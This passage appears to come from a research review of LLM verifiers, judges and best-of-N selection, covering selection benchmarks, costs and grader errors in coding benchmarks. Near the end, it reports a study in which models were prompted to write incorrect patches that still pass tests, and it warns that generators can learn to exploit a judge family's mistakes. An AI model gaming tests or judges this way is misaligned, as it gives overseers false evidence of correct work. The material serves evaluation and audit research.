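The small verifier trained on PRM800K nearly matched the Claude models on ProcessBench. But when it picked one of 16 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, it chose a correct one 33.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. It accepted about 79% of all proofs, although only about 30% were correct. The verifier trained on Lean labels scored 8 points lower on ProcessBench but picked a correct proof slightly more often, 35.9% of the time.

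A judge's scores can also correlate with answer quality across a whole benchmark without helping to choose between answers to the same question. For example, a judge might give 9 out of 10 to every answer to an easy question and 3 out of 10 to every answer to a hard one. Answers to easy questions are usually better, so the scores correlate with quality, but all the candidates for any one question are tied.

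In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), one judge's scores on 5,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.47 with true quality, but using them to select answers achieved only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over a random choice. About 67% of the pairs of answers had tied scores.

The scorer that best ranks answers to the same prompt may not be the best one for selecting training data from many prompts. In *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), the best scorer at ranking answers to the same prompt selected a worse set overall than a scorer trained to match each prompt's average rating.

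Selection also gets harder as the number of candidates grows. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were less accurate at picking a verified run from a group that included four to seven flawed ones than at comparing it with a single alternative. If a judge got each pair right 80% of the time, with independent errors, it would prefer the right answer to all five wrong ones only 33% of the time.

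Scores on judging benchmarks still partly predict how well a scorer selects responses. *RewardBench 2* reports a correlation of 0.87 between scorers' average results on the benchmark and their average results in best-of-N selection on other tasks. The correlation was weaker for instruction-following and trivia.

Rankings also change with the kind of task, as Lee and colleagues found across 14 subjects. *VerifierBench* (2026) compared how well models write programs that check the work of software agents. Kimi K2.6 ranked third when the programs checked tool calls but seventeenth when they checked the state in which an agent had left its environment. Qwen3.7 Plus ranked fourteenth on tool calls and second on the state of the environment.

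### Choosing among samples

In a selection test, the result depends on the candidates as well as the verifier. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. Three models each wrote one patch per bug, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among the three patches.

| Way of choosing a patch | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 76.1% |
| Always the best single model, Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% |
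| Gemini 2.5 Flash as verifier | 78.2% |
| Perfect choice | 84.4% |

The verifier achieved a quarter of the possible improvement over choosing patches at random. Selecting patches with it fixed seven more bugs than always using Claude Opus 4.5. The verifier would have had more opportunity to help if the pool had contained both right and wrong patches for more of the bugs.

To compare two verifiers, researchers need to give both the same candidates. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) does this with a fixed set of software repairs. After reinforcement learning, the verifier rejected 87.4% of the wrong repairs, up from 73.0%, and also accepted more of the correct ones. In a separate test with the same generator, replacing its verifier with the trained one raised the share of bugs fixed from 31.9% to 36.5%.

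The number of samples also affects the majority-vote baseline. With two samples, voting cannot improve on the first answer because two different answers tie, so almost any useful verifier will beat it. With more samples, voting can account for most of a reported gain, as it did in the OmegaPRM experiment.

GSM8K, MATH-500 and the AIME are now too easy to separate methods built on leading models. If a generator solves 97% of MATH-500, a perfect selector could correct at most 15 problems, while the standard error of the generator's accuracy is about 0.8 points, or four problems. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

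Researchers can still get a spread of scores on these sets by testing weak generators. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewriting a solution from the step with the lowest confidence. One of the paper's generators solved 9.4% of MATH-500 by itself, 11.4% with the best earlier method and 12.0% with the proposed one. The difference between the two methods is three problems, and it may not carry over to models that make fewer and subtler mistakes.

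### SELF-POT: success at a stated cost

Selection tests usually leave out the cost of selection. SELF-POT, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, counts the dollar cost of every model call, including calls for judging and criticism. Its 350 tasks are 60 competition mathematics problems, 100 programming problems, 160 workflows in simulated apps and 30 tasks in a computer terminal. The team finalized the tasks before running any methods on them.

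Five low-cost models took part: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B, GLM-5, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5. In mathematics and programming, the team compared a single answer with three alternatives:

- **Two answers.** A majority vote chooses in mathematics. In programming, the system keeps the program that passes more of the public examples supplied with the problem.
- **Three answers and a judge.** The model that wrote the answers reads all three and picks one.
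- **Revision.** The model criticises its answer and then revises it if necessary.

A single answer could use up to 131,072 tokens. Two answers could use up to twice that in total, and the other two methods up to four times that, though actual use was often lower. In workflows and terminal tasks, an agent's actions change its environment, so the models compared plans and carried out only one. In these tasks, revision meant a review after every two turns.

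The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a single attempt by the same model. Only two models had enough context for revision, and only three ran the alternatives on terminal tasks.

| Tasks | Two answers or plans | Three answers and a judge, or four plans | Revision or review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
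| Workflows | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
| Terminal | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

The workflow results partly measure whether models could follow the required format. When comparing two plans, GPT-OSS failed to complete the planning stages on 117 of 160 workflows, and MiniMax failed on 159. Those runs are weak evidence about whether comparing plans is useful.

Format failures also explain much of the loss in programming. The next table shows results from the comparison discussed earlier, in which Yang and colleagues applied different selection rules to the same saved programs. The last column covers the 98 cases with both correct and incorrect programs.

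| How the system chose | Correct, of 500 | Change from a single answer | Correct, of 98 mixed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 376 | −8.6 points | 61 |
| Model judge, or the first available program if the judge returned none | 437 | +3.6 points | 78 |
| Most public examples passed | 453 | +6.8 points | 94 |

At least one program was correct in 457 cases, so running the programs on the public examples identified nearly all the available successes. This also reduced the cost of model calls by 12–49%, depending on the model, because no judge was needed. These savings do not account for the computation used to run the examples.

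In mathematics, the judge got 186 answers right and a majority vote got 182. This difference may be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to +4.1 percentage points. Voting cost 12–21% less.

Yang and colleagues also asked whether a low-cost model with extra computation could replace a stronger one. They compared the five models with Claude Opus 5.5, which made one attempt at each task. The table shows the most accurate result from the low-cost models, or the cheapest of these if several tied. Costs are per task.

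| Tasks | Best low-cost result | Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 52 of 60, $0.176 | 57 of 60, $0.103 |
| Programming | 99 of 100, $0.013 | 93 of 100, $0.028 |
| Workflows | 82 of 160, $0.020 | 148 of 160, $0.097 |
| Terminal | 3 of 30, $0.307 | 13 of 30, $1.930 |

All four low-cost results came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In mathematics, Flash with a judge was less accurate and more expensive than Opus. Flash with a judge would have cost $0.088, slightly less than Opus, at DeepSeek's off-peak price, which is about half the peak rate used here. In programming, Flash won with a single answer, so its success was not due to extra computation.

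Each method ran only once per task, so the study does not measure how much the results vary between runs. Flash's improvement from 46 to 52 correct answers in mathematics was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The programming result is much clearer, although the team devised the additional selection rules after the main experiment.

### When the grader is wrong

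Opus's programming score of 93 understated its ability. Six of its seven failed programs used numpy, a common Python library that the grading software did not have. When Yang and colleagues installed it, all six passed and the score rose to 99, equal to Flash's.

Errors in benchmark tests can also change rankings. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and rechecked patches from the 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

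Other estimates range widely, partly because they count different things. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of passing patches were incorrect. *RoboBugBench* (2026) cites a study in which 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the reference fix, and another in which 77% of tasks accepted at least one incorrect patch. The 77% figure counts tasks, so it can be high even if most of the accepted patches are correct.

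Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for such gaps by having language models try to write wrong patches that would pass. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8%. A passing patch counted as a success if it behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one input. The difference appeared on an input described in the bug report for only 8.2% and 21.8% of tasks, respectively, so some of the other patches may be valid alternatives.

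An earlier version of the study reported a rate of 28.6%, which Arunkumar and colleagues quote as 28.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Rajan lowered the rate after finding that three of the 14 tasks had accepted only the reference fix or a trivial rewording of it. The sample came from only two software projects, so neither the earlier nor the revised rate is a reliable estimate for the whole benchmark.

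Newer benchmarks have similar gaps. Rajan found them in 23 of 100 sampled tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2 and 9 of 112 from DeepSWE. Ordinary submissions do not necessarily exploit these gaps. Language-model reviewers confirmed only 12 of 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches from leading models as wrong. Rajan treats this as a lower bound, and another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts.

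Stricter tests can reject correct work. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the *SWE-ABS* team found that 53 of the 500 tasks had added tests tied to details of the reference patch, and revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from the original benchmark on which models had performed inconsistently. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, or about 16% of the full benchmark even if every other task is sound.

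Model judges and answer matchers add errors. *Veritas* (2026) examined MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which a language model grades the answers. Given identical input twice at temperature zero, the judge changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks. Its instructions allow numerical errors of up to 5%, but on 100 tasks it failed answers that were 4% off. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found that widely used math answer checkers differed in reliability by up to 41 points, mostly because of how they handled spaces.

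*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns against training a generator on one model's verdicts and then using a judge from the same family for the final evaluation. If the generator has learned to exploit that family's mistakes, the exploits will look like improvements in the final score.

### What a fair comparison must report

- The generators, the number of candidates per problem and the coverage.
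- The number of problems whose candidates include both right and wrong answers, since only these test selection.
- Results for a single answer, a random choice, a majority vote and any inexpensive check that the task allows, all on the same candidates.
- Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, along with the threshold that produced them.
- How often the verifier returned no usable verdict, and what the system submitted in those cases.
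- The cost of every call, including judging and revision, with the prices used.
- The accuracy and cost of a stronger model that answers once.
- The uncertainty due to the choice of problems and to variation between repeated runs.
- The grader's version, software and measured errors in both directions, and whether it is related to the verifier or the source of the training rewards.
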